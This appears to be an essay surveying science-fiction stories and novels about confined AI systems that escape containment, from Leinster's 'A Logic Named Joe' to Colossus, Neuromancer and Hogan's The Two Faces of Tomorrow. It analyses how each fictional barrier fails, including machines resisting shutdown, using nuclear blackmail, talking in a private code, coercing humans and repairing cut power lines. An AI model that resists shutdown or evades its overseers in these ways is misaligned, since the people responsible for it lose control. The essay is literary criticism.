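# Novels about confined AI systems that reach the world's knowledge and escape

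## What is a containment-failure story, and where did it come from?

"Containment-failure story" is a convenient name for a story in which people build a thinking machine and confine it, then give it information or a connection to something outside, and can no longer contain it. Science fiction writers have told this story in novels, short stories and films since the 1940s, when the first electronic computers were built.

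In its full form the plot has four steps:

1. People confine a machine.
2. The machine gets information it did not have, or a connection to the world outside.
3. Its ability jumps.
4. Its influence spreads, until its makers can no longer stop it.

Containment, or confinement, means any arrangement meant to limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn, reach or affect, such as a locked room, a filter on the machine's answers or a rule about who may talk to it. One strict form is the air gap, the absence of any data connection between a computer and outside networks, so that information crosses only if somebody carries it. A gatekeeper is a person who can decide whether a confined machine gets information, access or release. In fiction this is usually a scientist or an operator, and the second step of the plot often depends on that person. A capability jump is a sudden large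 rise in what a system can do. The plot needs the rise to be sudden because the machine's keepers could notice a slow one and tighten the containment.

Many works have only two or three of the four steps, and the early ones tend to lack the first. They still differ from the older machine-revolt story, which requires a hostile machine. According to the *Computers* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, artificial brains in the pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s were prone to go mad and turn on their creators. Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926) is among its examples. In a containment-failure story, the barrier only has to give way, and the machine behind it may be obliging, indifferent or newly born.

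### Connection before confinement

Three short stories published between 1946 and 1965 contained most of the plot before the best-known novels about confined computers appeared. In all three, the trouble starts with a connection, and nobody has set out to imprison a mind.

The first is also the most detailed. *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) describes a country where every household owns a "logic", a terminal with keys and a screen. (Murray Leinster was the pen name of Will F. Jenkins.) Each logic connects to a "tank", a large building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, and the tanks connect to one another across the country. People use their logics to telephone, watch programmes, check the weather, keep accounts and get expert advice. The only containment is a set of censor circuits, which block certain questions and display a notice that public policy forbids the service. The circuits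 are meant to keep some answers from the public, especially children, and nobody has thought to confine the logics themselves.

Joe is a logic with a manufacturing fault too small for precision gauges to detect. It passes the factory's tests, and the narrator, a repairman, wonders in passing whether it hid its difference because the company would have scrapped it. The Korlanovitch family has Joe installed, and one Sunday the children leave it switched on at noon. By two o'clock it has explored the tanks, disabled the censor circuits and set the other logics to advertise a new service, in which anyone who wants to do something but does not know how can just ask.

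The technical change is modest. An ordinary logic retrieves facts, while Joe makes the network combine them, so its answers include things no human has discovered. When a repairman jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife, he first has to say whether she is blonde. The screen then names an ingredient of green shoe polish that poisons only blonde women, and adds that the finding comes from the service, not from a human experiment. A drunk gets a recipe for a sobering drink and makes a fortune from it, a fourteen-year-old boy gets a counterfeiting machine, and a researcher gets the solution to an electronics problem that colleagues had worked on for thirty years. Over the next twenty-four hours, there are fifty-four more robberies than usual, all of them expertly planned.

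Joe has no grudge against anyone. Leinster's narrator explains that it only wants to work properly, unlike the ambitious robots in other stories that decide to replace humanity. The worst episode starts with an innocent request. A woman from the narrator's past asks her logic how to find him, but the tanks have no listing under his name. Joe responds by having the logics ask their users who they are. The new "secretarial service" finds the narrator, but it also gives anybody's debts, arrests and marital history to whoever types in the name.

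The censor circuits fail because they belong to the same switching system that every logic uses to fetch answers, so a logic that can close relays to reach a fact can also close the relays that hold a block in place. Technicians try to block the dangerous subjects one at a time, starting with high explosives, but questions come in faster than they can work. The narrator then demands that they shut the tank down. The technician replies that the tank does the computing for every business office, distributes 94 percent of all broadcasts and carries every person-to-person call, so without it people would have to go back to a civilisation they have forgotten how to run.

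Yet the narrator undoes the whole thing in an afternoon. He reasons that only a logic could have devised the new service, so he goes to a coin-operated logic in a restaurant and asks it where the unusual machine is. Logics cannot give false answers, so it prints the address. He swaps Joe for a spare and carries it home to his cellar. An earlier scene hints that this will work, because the service vanished from every screen the moment the father switched Joe off for the night on Sunday. Joe's influence was everywhere, even though it was a single machine in a living room with an ordinary off switch. The narrator is still tempted to use Joe. He keeps thinking of the money it could make him, and of asking it how an old man might stop being old. The first of these stories therefore ends where many later ones begin, with a machine shut away below ground and a gatekeeper who has a reason to turn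 it on.

Modern readers tend to praise the story as prophecy because it has desktop computers in the home, a rough equivalent of the internet and some of the social problems that came with it. A writer for the Computer History Museum is more sceptical that authors foresee technology, and calls such hits "lucky guesses". On that view, most writers were writing about an old theme, people's dependence on their tools and the fear of losing control of them, and few were trying to predict anything. This seems the better reading of Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe*, in which the tank stays on because people have come to need it, not because of anything Joe does.

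Eight years later, *Answer* (Brown, 1954) described a machine that cannot be switched off. In this story of about 250 words, an engineer solders the last connection in a circuit that will join the computers of all ninety-six billion inhabited planets in the universe into a single machine holding the knowledge of every galaxy. He throws the switch. A colleague then asks whether there is a God, a question chosen because no single computer has been able to answer it. The machine replies that there is now. The engineer leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

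In *Answer*, the computers already cover the universe before anyone joins them, so nothing is confined at the start and nothing has to spread. The story consists of only the second and third steps. The capability jump happens all at once, when a switch turns billions of limited calculators into a god. The change becomes irreversible just as abruptly, through the lightning, and Fredric Brown doesn't explain how a computing circuit comes to control the weather. That hardly matters in a joke with a frightening last line, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who took the story as a model of how a real machine might escape human control.

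Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" applied the idea to a machine that already existed, the world's telephone system. In the opening line, every telephone on Earth starts to ring at the same minute, on a date in December 2005 in the version a reader quoted in reply to merocet (2006), *Help me find an old sci-fi short story*. The journalist John Markoff summarised the rest in the *New York Times*, in a passage that History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* reproduces. An ever more interconnected network spontaneously begins to act like a newborn baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

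Clarke's characters connect telephones, and the network as a whole becomes a mind. The comparison with a baby suggests that the network causes chaos while testing what it can do, without any plan of conquest. The choice of machine largely explains why nobody can reverse the process. A telephone network has no single room where one person could turn it off, and in Markoff's summary it has taken control of the systems that governments would need in order to respond. Fidelman (2015), writing on a mailing list for network operators, passed on another member's recollection of the ending, in which the telephone bell tolls for the human race. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited the story as an inspiration.

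Sources disagree about when Clarke's story was first published. History of Information gives 1961. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives January 1965 in its entry on AI, but January 1964 in its *Computers* entry and its account of *Playboy*'s fiction. January 1965 is correct. Westfahl (2018), in *Arthur C. Clarke*, lists the first printing, with page numbers, as *Playboy*, volume 12, number 1, and two other Clarke stories that the magazine ran in 1964 are in volume 11. The encyclopedia's *Playboy* dates also look unreliable, since they place another Clarke story, "Maelstrom II", three years earlier than Westfahl does. The 1965 date puts Clarke's story of a waking network less than two years before the first famous novel about a defence computer, where the 1961 date would have left a gap of five years.

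The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on AI pairs Brown's story with Clarke's as early treatments of intelligence as an emergent phenomenon, meaning a property that a whole system has and its separate parts lack. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that any big enough computer would think. The entry calls the emergent version "rather more sophisticated", which is fair, but neither story explains why more connections would produce a mind rather than just a busier network. Leinster is the most careful of the three on this point. Joe needs both a physical peculiarity and access to the tanks, and other logics with the same access behave like appliances until Joe interferes with them.

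### A machine worth locking up, and a wire

A story about confinement needs a machine that somebody would want to confine. Fiction already had a computer as big as a building in A. E. van Vogt's Games Machine, from a 1945 serial, and went on picturing advanced computers that way for decades, but it was the Cold War that gave writers a reason to confine them. During the 1950s the United States built SAGE, an air-defence system whose computers occupied windowless concrete blockhouses, took in radar data over telephone lines and helped to direct fighter aircraft. Such a computer was secret, enormously expensive and close to the control of weapons. The guards and access rules that kept foreign spies away from it also cut it off from everyone else. If the machine could think, these precautions would imprison it. D. F. Jones imagined a thinking machine of this kind in *Colossus* (1966), whose title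 character is an American defence computer.

Time-sharing gave novelists a plausible way for a confined program to escape. Early computers ran one job at a time for the people in the building. Under time-sharing, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated in 1961, many users sit at separate terminals and the computer switches among them so fast that each seems to have it alone. The terminals can be far from the machine, because an ordinary telephone line can carry the traffic. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was the great promoter of time-sharing. Antenna (2009), a newsletter, credits him with foreseeing a close coupling of people and computers through networks, and with starting the US public funding that went into building one. A telephone line carries data both ways, so if a distant user can send instructions in, a program might send itself out, as the one in Thomas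 J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) does.

It is uncertain how far the hardware caused the fiction. The dates fit, and novels about military computers on telephone lines plainly borrow from real ones. But writers did not need real networks to imagine connected computers. Leinster described a national data network in the spring of 1946, within weeks of the US Army's first public showing of ENIAC, an electronic computer that filled a large room and had no network to join. Defence installations and time-sharing lines made it plausible to put a confined mind and a means of escape in the same plot. They thus gave the story its first step, confinement, which Leinster, Brown and Clarke had left out.

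### What the plot assumes

With all four steps in place, the story depends on three assumptions about machines and the people who keep them.

The first is that any barrier people put around a capable machine eventually fails, whether through the machine's skill, a gatekeeper's decision or the fact that a sealed machine is of little use to its owners. *A Logic Named Joe* has evidence for and against this. The censor circuits last about two hours, but the cellar is still holding on the final page.

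The second assumption is that an AI's ability increases suddenly. Joe goes from children's programmes to new chemistry in an afternoon, and Brown's machine makes its leap instantly. If real systems improve in steps that people can measure as they happen, the plot loses much of its urgency, although a barrier can also fail slowly.

The third is that influence spreads by itself, so a machine needs no more help from anyone once it is outside. The early stories differ most on this point. Clarke's network takes over the world's other systems through its own connections. Joe reaches every screen in the country without leaving the Korlanovitches' living room, but its recipes for poison and counterfeit money have no effect until somebody decides to follow them.

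## What kinds of confinement do the novels imagine?

Novelists confine machines in different ways, and a barrier's weak point depends on what it restricts. A fortress limits who can touch the machine, a censor limits what it knows, laws and built-in limits cap how clever it may become, and a rule of isolation governs what it may connect to. D. F. Jones, Philip K. Dick, William Gibson and Satoshi Hase each wrote a novel that relies mainly on one of these barriers. The sorting is rough, since all four machines are also kept behind some physical barrier. It also leaves out James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), where confinement is an experiment, and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the machine starts out dormant in an archive.

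### A fortress against its makers

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America spends ten years building a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, then gives it sole control of the country's nuclear missiles. Once the machine is running, "no human being can touch Colossus" (Kirkus Reviews, 1967), let alone turn it off. Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adds a radioactive moat and gives the computer its own nuclear reactor, so nobody can cut the power.

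The walls around Colossus keep people out, protecting the computer from enemy attack, sabotage and any later change of mind by its own government. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes the official case for such a machine, which is that it feels no fear, hate or envy and "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat". The reviewer, Mark Yon, finds the missing safeguards one of the weaker parts of the set-up. Jones explains that safeguards would have made Colossus vulnerable, which Yon calls "plausible, but not great". The explanation is better than Yon allows, because a spy could use any override that a president could use, and one of the project's senior mathematicians turns out to be a Soviet spy.

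Charles Forbin, the computer's designer, has doubts from the start. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, recounts how a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin answers that it should be required reading for everybody else. But Forbin's doubts are about the machine's power, and nobody has prepared for the possibility that it might want something.

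Soon after Colossus starts work, it reports that another system like it exists. In the film, the CIA had noticed signs of a large Soviet defence project without knowing what it was, so the computer has already inferred more from the evidence than the analysts did. The Soviet Union then announces Guardian, its own defence computer, and Colossus asks for a direct line to it. According to the summary by the book's publisher, Hachette Australia, this alarms Forbin because a machine he built should not be able to ask for anything. He agrees anyway because a link seems to fit the computer's defensive mission. In the film, the president also hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. Guardian makes the same request of its makers, and Moscow consents.

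The two computers start with elementary mathematics. In the film, their first messages are as simple as "two times one is two", which amuses the people watching. The exchange soon moves through advanced mathematics to scientific theories that no human knows, too fast for either side to follow. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* singles this scene out as impressive. Sargent adds a shared code that only the two machines can read, which makes supervision hopeless.

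The president and the Soviet leader agree to cut the link, mostly because they fear that the computers are trading military secrets. They are not yet worried about the machines themselves. The cut works because people still control the equipment the line runs through. Both computers demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian launches one at Texas, and both refuse to shoot down the incoming weapons until the line is reopened. In the novel, the leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, though the explosions kill thousands of people. In the film, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus the Forbin Project* notes, Colossus stops the Soviet missile but the American one lands.

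The humans had a working containment measure, but they lost because they had already given Colossus control of the missiles. The design assumes that Colossus will only respond to threats. Once it has an aim of its own, its defenses against the Soviet Union work equally well against Forbin.

Forbin's team cannot reach the computer, so they try to disable the warheads, which human crews still service, during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, sets off a tampered warhead in its silo, and has a Soviet missile destroy Los Angeles. Jones kept this premise in the first sequel, where, according to Dellinger's summary, the conspirators manage to strip Colossus of its memory only by following instructions radioed from Mars.

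The film did poorly in cinemas, and in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), Keith Roysdon still treats it as neglected. He returned to it after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Roysdon remembers a shot of a boy in a crowd wearing a Colossus T-shirt just as the computer is about to announce its terms, and he compares the boy with people who welcome AI today. The comparison suits the film, but it suits the first sequel better because by then a sect worships the machine.

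*La IA y un libro que anticipó (casi) todo*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, also from 2026 and also prompted by Coxon, draws closer parallels. In its reading, Colossus keeps the peace as instructed and sacrifices freedom to do so, but is not evil. The article connects this with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. This is a fair account of the book. The article is less convincing when it attributes to Forbin the illusion of control that some AI researchers now admit to. Forbin does underestimate his machine, but his government deliberately gave up control of Colossus and boasted about doing so.

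La Nación also likens the Soviet-American arms race to today's rivalry with China and between companies. Rivalry explains why the two governments in Jones's novel each build a machine, but the disaster begins when the machines cooperate. The novel's closest parallel to Coxon's fear of systems that improve themselves comes late, when Colossus orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight.

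### Keeping news from the ruler

The computer in Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) is also housed in a fortress, but it is confined mainly by one official who keeps information from it. After an atomic war that ended in 1992, seventy nations decided that human beings could not be trusted to govern themselves. According to Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan’s Hammer by Philip K. Dick*, they handed world government to the computer, Vulcan 3, and an organisation called Unity carries out its decisions. By 2029 a movement called the Healers is in revolt.

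Worlds Without End's *Vulcan's Hammer* describes a stronghold deep under Switzerland where only Jason Dill, Unity's managing director, has access to Vulcan 3. Dill does not tell the computer about the rebel Healers. He is acting on advice from its predecessor, Vulcan 2, an elderly machine that he still feeds with punched cards and that can take a day to answer. Vulcan 2 has warned him that Vulcan 3 would order a mass execution of the rebels. The censorship therefore protects the Healers, and people at large, from the computer that governs them. Vulcan 2 had itself founded the Healers, having worked out that Vulcan 3 would develop something close to a living creature's drive to survive.

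Dill's method assumes that a computer knows only what somebody tells it. The literary scholar Kanjing He (2025), in *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick’s Vulcan’s Hammer*, cites the passages where this assumption fails. Vulcan 3 first infers the revolt by using what Dick calls "general historic principles" to deduce the social conflicts that must be developing in the world outside, and Dill sweats as he realises what kind of mind he is dealing with. Vulcan 3 also builds flying machines, the "hammers" of the title, which Dick describes as "mobile data-collecting units". These let it observe the world without depending on Dill, and it later turns them into weapons.

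Vulcan 3 also notices the gap left by the reports Dill withholds, and suspects that its humans are hiding something. Reviews from My Couch's *PKD predates ‘Terminator’ with ‘Vulcan’s Hammer’ (1960)* adds that Dill and both computers know somebody is withholding information, but all misjudge what that means. It is hard to see how Dill could have done much better. The rebels are killing Unity officials, so a censor would have to suppress the political news, account for the dead, and keep inventing a world in which none of it happened. The amount of forged data required would grow with how much the computer needs to know in order to rule.

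Hiding facts from Vulcan 3 is the one human safeguard in the system, but it is also treason, because Unity governs on the principle that Vulcan 3 decides and people obey. Dill faces that charge at a council meeting in Geneva, where a fight breaks out and he is killed.

In a January 1960 letter to his agent, before expanding his 1953 story into a novel, Dick called the story "a botched job". Critics have also disliked the novel, and Fantasy Literature quotes Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin, who ranks it among his two worst science fiction novels. The ending, in which the Unity director William Barris leads the Healers into the fortress and destroys Vulcan 3 with a bomb, is rushed. Even so, Dick saw that a good enough reasoner can often reconstruct what its keepers leave out, a point about censorship missing from the grander *Colossus*.

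### Police, limits and hired help

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the barrier is legal. Reiss-Davis (2005), in *Wintermute and Neuromancer, Godlike AIs*, calls it the first popular novel of cyberpunk, science fiction about computer networks, big corporations and the criminals who live off both. The book's vocabulary spread beyond fiction, and Brians (2016), in *Study Materials*, mentions several websites named after Wintermute, one of its two main AIs.

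AI is an ordinary commercial product in Gibson's world, and the Tessier-Ashpool family company owns two of them, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Each does a limited job, supervised by the Turing Registry. LitCharts' *Turing Police* describes the registry's agents as an international force that keeps AIs from growing too powerful or self-aware. The law protects humanity from machines that might surpass it, and it applies to the machines' owners as well.

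Physical limits back up the police. In a passage quoted by *ahead of curve* (2023), a recording of a dead hacker's mind tells Case, the living hacker at the centre of the story, that hard-wired "shackles" stop an AI from getting smarter. If an AI starts to work out how to improve itself, the Turing police are meant to erase it within a nanosecond: "Every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead."

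Wintermute wants to merge with Neuromancer into something larger than either, but the shackles prevent this and it cannot remove them itself. Removing them requires breaking through the electronic defences around the company's AIs and, at the same time, speaking a password to a terminal inside the family's home on a space station. Wintermute's construction prevents it from learning the password, so it recruits people. It uses Armitage, a front man whose personality it has assembled on top of a ruined soldier's, to hire Case for the break-in and a mercenary called Molly for the journey to the terminal. It pays for surgery to repair Case's damaged nervous system, then keeps him loyal with sacs of poison in his bloodstream that will undo the repair if he fails to finish the job.

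The barrier depends on the assumption that a machine which cannot alter itself will stay as it is. But nothing in Wintermute's wiring stops it from offering money or medical treatment to people who can alter it, or from threatening them. The dead hacker also sees that this is hard to police, because an outsider has no obvious way to tell whether the company or its AI, acting alone, made a payment, signed a contract or booked travel.

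The Turing police do discover the plot. According to the fan-run William Gibson Wiki, the owner of a black-market clinic in Chiba City applied for seven basic patents after carrying out a groundbreaking operation, and then turned up with a controlling interest in three major medical research groups. The operation was the surgery on Case. The investigators regard it as Wintermute's first mistake, and they trace the money back. Their treaties give them wide freedom to act across borders. Three agents reach the space station and arrest Case, but Wintermute uses the station's own machinery to kill them. The police find the plot in time to stop it but cannot protect their officers on a station whose machines Wintermute can control.

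In Gibson's novel, Marie-France Tessier, who had the AIs Wintermute and Neuromancer built, wanted to merge them with her family in a kind of shared mind. The teaching notes *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues* infer that the Turing police would not allow it, which left the two AIs cut off from each other. Wintermute feels compelled to merge but cannot explain why, and late in the novel Case concludes that Marie-France gave it this compulsion. On that reading, Wintermute is carrying out its maker's plan against the Turing police when it revolts against its limits. Neuromancer tries to prevent the merger, perhaps because it does not want to die.

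Molly reaches the terminal, the family's heir speaks the word, and the two machines merge. The merged machine spreads through the whole computer network and contacts a similar mind near Alpha Centauri. It does not conquer anyone, and when Case asks how things are different now, it tells him they aren't, so readers never learn whether the Turing police were right to be so afraid.

### Superhuman machines kept offline

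In Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, a Japanese serial of 2011–2012 published as a book in October 2012, a few dozen machines cleverer than people exist by 2105. Their owners keep them air-gapped under the supervision of an international agency. This worldwide policy is meant to protect human society from minds it can no longer check, while still letting people use them.

Higgins, one of these machines, belongs to the company Memeframe and works out how the world's humanoid service robots should behave. It also designs things that human engineers could not have invented and do not fully understand. These include the five humanoid robots of the Lacia class, which escape from the company's Tokyo laboratory at the start of the story. Lacia herself saves a high-school student, Arato Endo, from an attack by another robot, and in return asks him to become her owner and take responsibility for everything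 she does. She later proves to be a superhuman intelligence too, but outside the system of isolation.

Higgins can influence the outside world without a connection, though the arrangement assumes it can't. Memeframe keeps it for its designs, which are worth nothing until the company carries them out of the building and manufactures them. Inspecting the designs first would help only if people could understand them, and they often can't, which is why Higgins is isolated. Lacia's bargain with Arato shows a legal weakness too. The law requires a human owner to answer for a robot's actions, and Arato, a teenager who has just escaped death, agrees to do so with little idea of what he is accepting.

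### The four barriers side by side

| Novel | What the barrier restricts | Who is protected from whom | Assumption behind it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Physical access to the machine | The machine from enemies, saboteurs and its own makers | It will act only against threats | It wants a link and uses its missiles to get one |
| *Vulcan's Hammer* | News of a revolt | The rebels from the ruling computer | It knows only what people tell it | It infers the revolt and builds its own scouts |
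| *Neuromancer* | Growth in ability | Humanity from AIs and their owners | An AI that cannot alter itself will stay as it is | It hires people to remove the limits |
| *Beatless* | Connection to networks | Society from superhuman machines | A machine with no connection has no influence | Its inventions leave the building |

Only Jones's barrier keeps people out instead of keeping the machine in, and it has the worst outcome. The other three leave people a way to intervene. Barris can carry a bomb into Vulcan 3's fortress, and the Turing police can arrest Case, but Forbin can't get inside Colossus and has no accomplice to arrest.

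Each machine gets past its barrier without force, using abilities or resources that come with its work. Colossus uses the weapons that it exists to control, and Higgins is influential because its owners sell what it designs. Vulcan 3 can guess at a revolt because a computer that governs the world has to understand how societies behave. The company did not build Wintermute to recruit burglars, but an AI that handles a corporation's affairs will have the money and contacts to do so. Removing these abilities and resources would have strengthened each barrier but left the machine nearly useless.

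Gibson's hard-wired limit works surprisingly well compared with the other forms of confinement. Wintermute can forge a personality, hire a surgeon and kill three policemen, but it never learns the password, which a member of the family that owns it has to say aloud.

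## What happens when novelists treat confinement as an experiment?

In two novels, people expect trouble and so experiment far from Earth, whereas the keepers in Jones, Dick, Gibson and Hase hope that their barriers will hold. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), scientists build a machine with a will to survive, put it in charge of a space station and repeatedly try to switch it off. In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), a crew in deep space has to build a conscious machine, far enough away that a disaster should kill only the people on board.

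Hogan's scientists are testing whether they can control a machine, while Herbert's planners mainly want the machine and treat control as a precaution. By the end of both novels, nobody can switch the machine off. How much the planners could learn from that depends on how they set up the test.

### Hogan's space station

In Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a global computer network called TITAN manages most human affairs in the twenty-first century and has brought peace and plenty. It has no common sense, however. According to reader reviews on LibraryThing, it almost kills people by carrying out a demolition job in a logical but unreasonable way. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, wants to fix this by making the network more intelligent. But nobody can guarantee that a more intelligent TITAN won't put its own aims ahead of its instructions.

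The authorities therefore have to decide whether to let TITAN grow. In the chapters that the publisher, Baen Books, has put online, the argument depends entirely on whether a test system can stop people from deactivating it. The risk is acceptable unless the system devises such an "unpullable plug".

The test takes place on Janus, a wheel-shaped station a mile and a half across, with towns, farms, lakes and its own factories. The planners name the computer complex that runs it Spartacus, after the leader of a Roman slave revolt, which suggests they know the computers might rebel.

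A computer with no interest in staying on would not resist being switched off, and the test would end at once. Dyer's colleague Kim leads the group that gives the computer this interest. In another chapter from Baen Books, she shows Dyer a trial run on Earth. Her group has given a machine two sets of tasks and labelled one set high priority, but has programmed in an instinct to do the other. Each time the machine doesn't get to a low-priority task, the urge grows stronger. After twenty hours on its own, the machine has reversed its priorities. It hasn't done any high-priority work for over an hour and ignores every override command, and Kim stops it by cutting the power.

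On Janus, the corresponding instinct is survival. The crew will switch key parts of Spartacus off and then on again, since a machine that stays off can't learn. After enough repetitions, Spartacus should start experimenting with ways to stop the interruptions.

Frank Wescott, a programmer on the team, thinks this is an expensive way to prove the obvious. He argues that a machine cannot prevent anyone from cutting its power with a hand-operated switch. Another scientist, Fred Hayes, answers with a demonstration. A supervising computer runs a small machine tool, and Hayes invites his colleagues to break the tool. They pull out a circuit, and a flying repair drone replaces it. Wescott throws a cable in the bin, unbolts the main motor and takes an axe to the power and data line. The drones repair all of it. He wins only by disabling the supervising computer, but in a network the size of TITAN,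 any of thousands of other computers could have taken its place.

Some of the team wonder why they should give Spartacus drones when these will make the humans' job harder. Dyer says that the drones stand for whatever physical control future systems will have on Earth. This is a fair way to build a model, but the result depends on a guess about what those systems will be able to reach.

### The rounds

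Before the expedition leaves, Melvin Krantz, one of the planners, explains the test to the garrison's officers. His briefing (also online at Baen Books) resembles preregistration, in which researchers write down in advance how they will interpret each possible result. The targets are ten "Super-Primaries", the nodes that coordinate the rest of the system. Shutting them down should put Spartacus to sleep and leave the station habitable.

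| What the crew does | What Spartacus might do | What the planners would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts a node's power through the ordinary switching system | Reroutes the power | Not much, as they expect to lose this round |
| Breaks the line at a hand-operated substation | Sends drones to build a bypass | It has traced the cause to a place outside itself |
| Tears out the bypass each time it appears | Keeps rebuilding it | People would win on Earth, and the experiment can stop |
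| Comes back to tear it out again | Blocks the way in | It can anticipate trouble and act to prevent it |
| Forces a way in, then shuts off the solar plant that powers Spartacus | Keeps running | Adequate safeguards for a global system are impracticable |

Krantz's argument for the middle row is that the garrison, with thousands of people at work, can do damage faster than the drones can repair it, so a machine that only repairs itself will eventually lose. The danger begins when the machine works out that whatever is causing the damage must be able to reach the place where the damage occurs.

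General Linsay, who commands the garrison, draws a line under the last row. People could copy every measure above the line on Earth, so the humans win if any of them holds Spartacus. If they have to go beyond the line, they have lost, and the crew may do whatever it likes to save itself. Ships standing by would fire missiles at the station's solar dishes, and would do so automatically if they lost contact. If that failed, everyone would evacuate.

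Krantz tells the officers that a standby fusion plant guarantees they will win in the end, because it runs on a separate circuit and would keep the people alive while Spartacus had no power. But in another chapter published by Baen Books, a lecture on the station's layout places the standby reactor in "Detroit", the fully automated factory complex where the drones are assembled. The planners have put their reserve power supply in the part of the station where Spartacus can make things.

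In Yukinobu Hoshino's manga version, the early rounds go as Krantz predicted, according to Key Collector Comics' summary, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #4*. Dyer closes off one power route after another, Spartacus opens new ones, and its drones mend the physical break. By the next issue, the drones have tapped directly into the fusion reactor, according to Key Collector Comics' *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #5*. Cutting off the sunlight can no longer be relied on to stop Spartacus, so the missiles no longer serve their purpose either.

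The planners had also thought too little about what they might be fighting. Krantz thinks it very unlikely that Spartacus will form any idea of human beings as opponents. One reviewer on LibraryThing finds this absurdly conservative and asks whether these people have ever read science fiction. The reviewer adds that even if Krantz is right, Spartacus could kill people without knowing they exist, because it might discover by trial that a lethal action relieves its urge.

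### How the fight on Janus ends

By the manga's eleventh issue, according to Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)*, Spartacus has cut the humans' communications and built a barrier around its own systems. The military is discussing a nuclear option that was not in Krantz's briefing, and Dyer and Spartacus have each begun to wonder what the other is.

According to the LibraryThing reviewer who describes the novel's ending in most detail, the fighting ends because Spartacus comes to see the humans as fellow intelligences. This puts off a nuclear explosion aboard Janus, and a brighter future follows. Linsay's final assault saves lives but does not decide the outcome. Another reader finds the ending logical but slightly hard to believe, because it also requires a career soldier to trust a scientific theory over his own instincts.

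Hogan's first assumption is that a machine that has encountered people only as a recurring fault in its power supply could work out that they have minds. This is plausible enough, because Spartacus has spent the whole conflict predicting what people will do, and the best way to predict a person is to consider what they want.

The second assumption, that a machine which recognises a mind will want to spare it, doesn't follow from the first. Gibson's Wintermute understands Case well and uses that knowledge to put poison in his blood. Interrogators and confidence tricksters also have to understand minds. Spartacus has an instinct for its own survival, and if it knew that its opponents shared that instinct, it could just as easily use the knowledge to choose where to attack.

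Hogan prepares readers for Spartacus's change of heart. In an early experiment, a prototype program learns everyday common sense, such as how to fry an egg, through a simulated man named Hector. At one point Hector protects his dog, so Spartacus descends from a program that has already looked after another creature. That makes the ending less arbitrary, but readers still have to accept that this concern survived when Kim's group gave Spartacus an opposing instinct. Hogan, who acknowledges the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, explains how Spartacus learns to fight much more carefully than why it stops.

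The planners have lost by their own rule. Linsay said beforehand that if Spartacus drove them past the last practicable measure, they would have to admit that no adequate safeguard for a worldwide system was possible. The peace on Janus doesn't change this result, because nobody designed it and nobody knows whether it would happen again, so a cautious government that read the report would leave TITAN alone.

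### Herbert's expendable ships

In Herbert's novel, people have already made an artificial consciousness once, on an island in Puget Sound in the north-western United States. A message from the site warned of a "rogue consciousness", slaughter followed, and the island vanished. Herbert leaves this in the background. In the opening chapter, which Baen Books has online, a crew member recalls only that the old project broke down in "insane destruction of people and matériel".

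The planners have since moved the work to the Moon, and from there into deep space. The starship *Earthling* carries a crew of six and three thousand colonists in hibernation, all clones raised in isolation. They believe they are going to settle a planet of Tau Ceti, but no habitable planet exists there. A human brain, taken from an infant who was going to die, controls the ship, and it has two backups. When the story opens, two of the brains have shut down and the third has killed three of the crew, so the survivors have had to kill it. They cannot run the ship by hand for the two-hundred-year crossing. Their remaining hope of completing the voyage at full speed is to make the ship's computer conscious.

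The planners designed the ship to fail. O'Reilly (1981), in *Frank Herbert*, explains that experts in an earlier project kept wandering away from the central problem, as if they unconsciously resisted it. The planners concluded that people would concentrate only if their lives depended on the answer, so they also built in further accidents to keep up the pressure.

The main containment is distance, but there is also a destruct mechanism. The prologue, which StoryBundle's *Destination Void* reproduces, shows it destroying an earlier ship, the fifth. Morgan Hempstead, the project's director, watches a recording with his staff. Past the orbit of Pluto, the ship makes a turn that ought to be impossible and heads straight back. A capsule containing its research separates from the ship, a laser relays the destruct command and the ship explodes. The camera then searches the wreckage for the recording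 box. When the sight of a dead crewman upsets a woman in the room, Hempstead announces that clones are property and that anyone who forgets it will leave the base.

On the seventh ship, the engineer, Bickel, tries to add a safeguard of his own. He builds a test device, the Ox, which can draw on the main computer through a one-way gate that is meant to keep a failed experiment from spreading to the systems that keep everyone alive. The planners have secretly defeated this in advance. Connections missing from the ship's diagrams carry all of Bickel's work into the main computer, and before long the Ox is the only way to reach it. The planners evidently regard the whole ship as the container and don't want a smaller one inside it. Every experiment therefore runs on the machine that supplies the crew's air.

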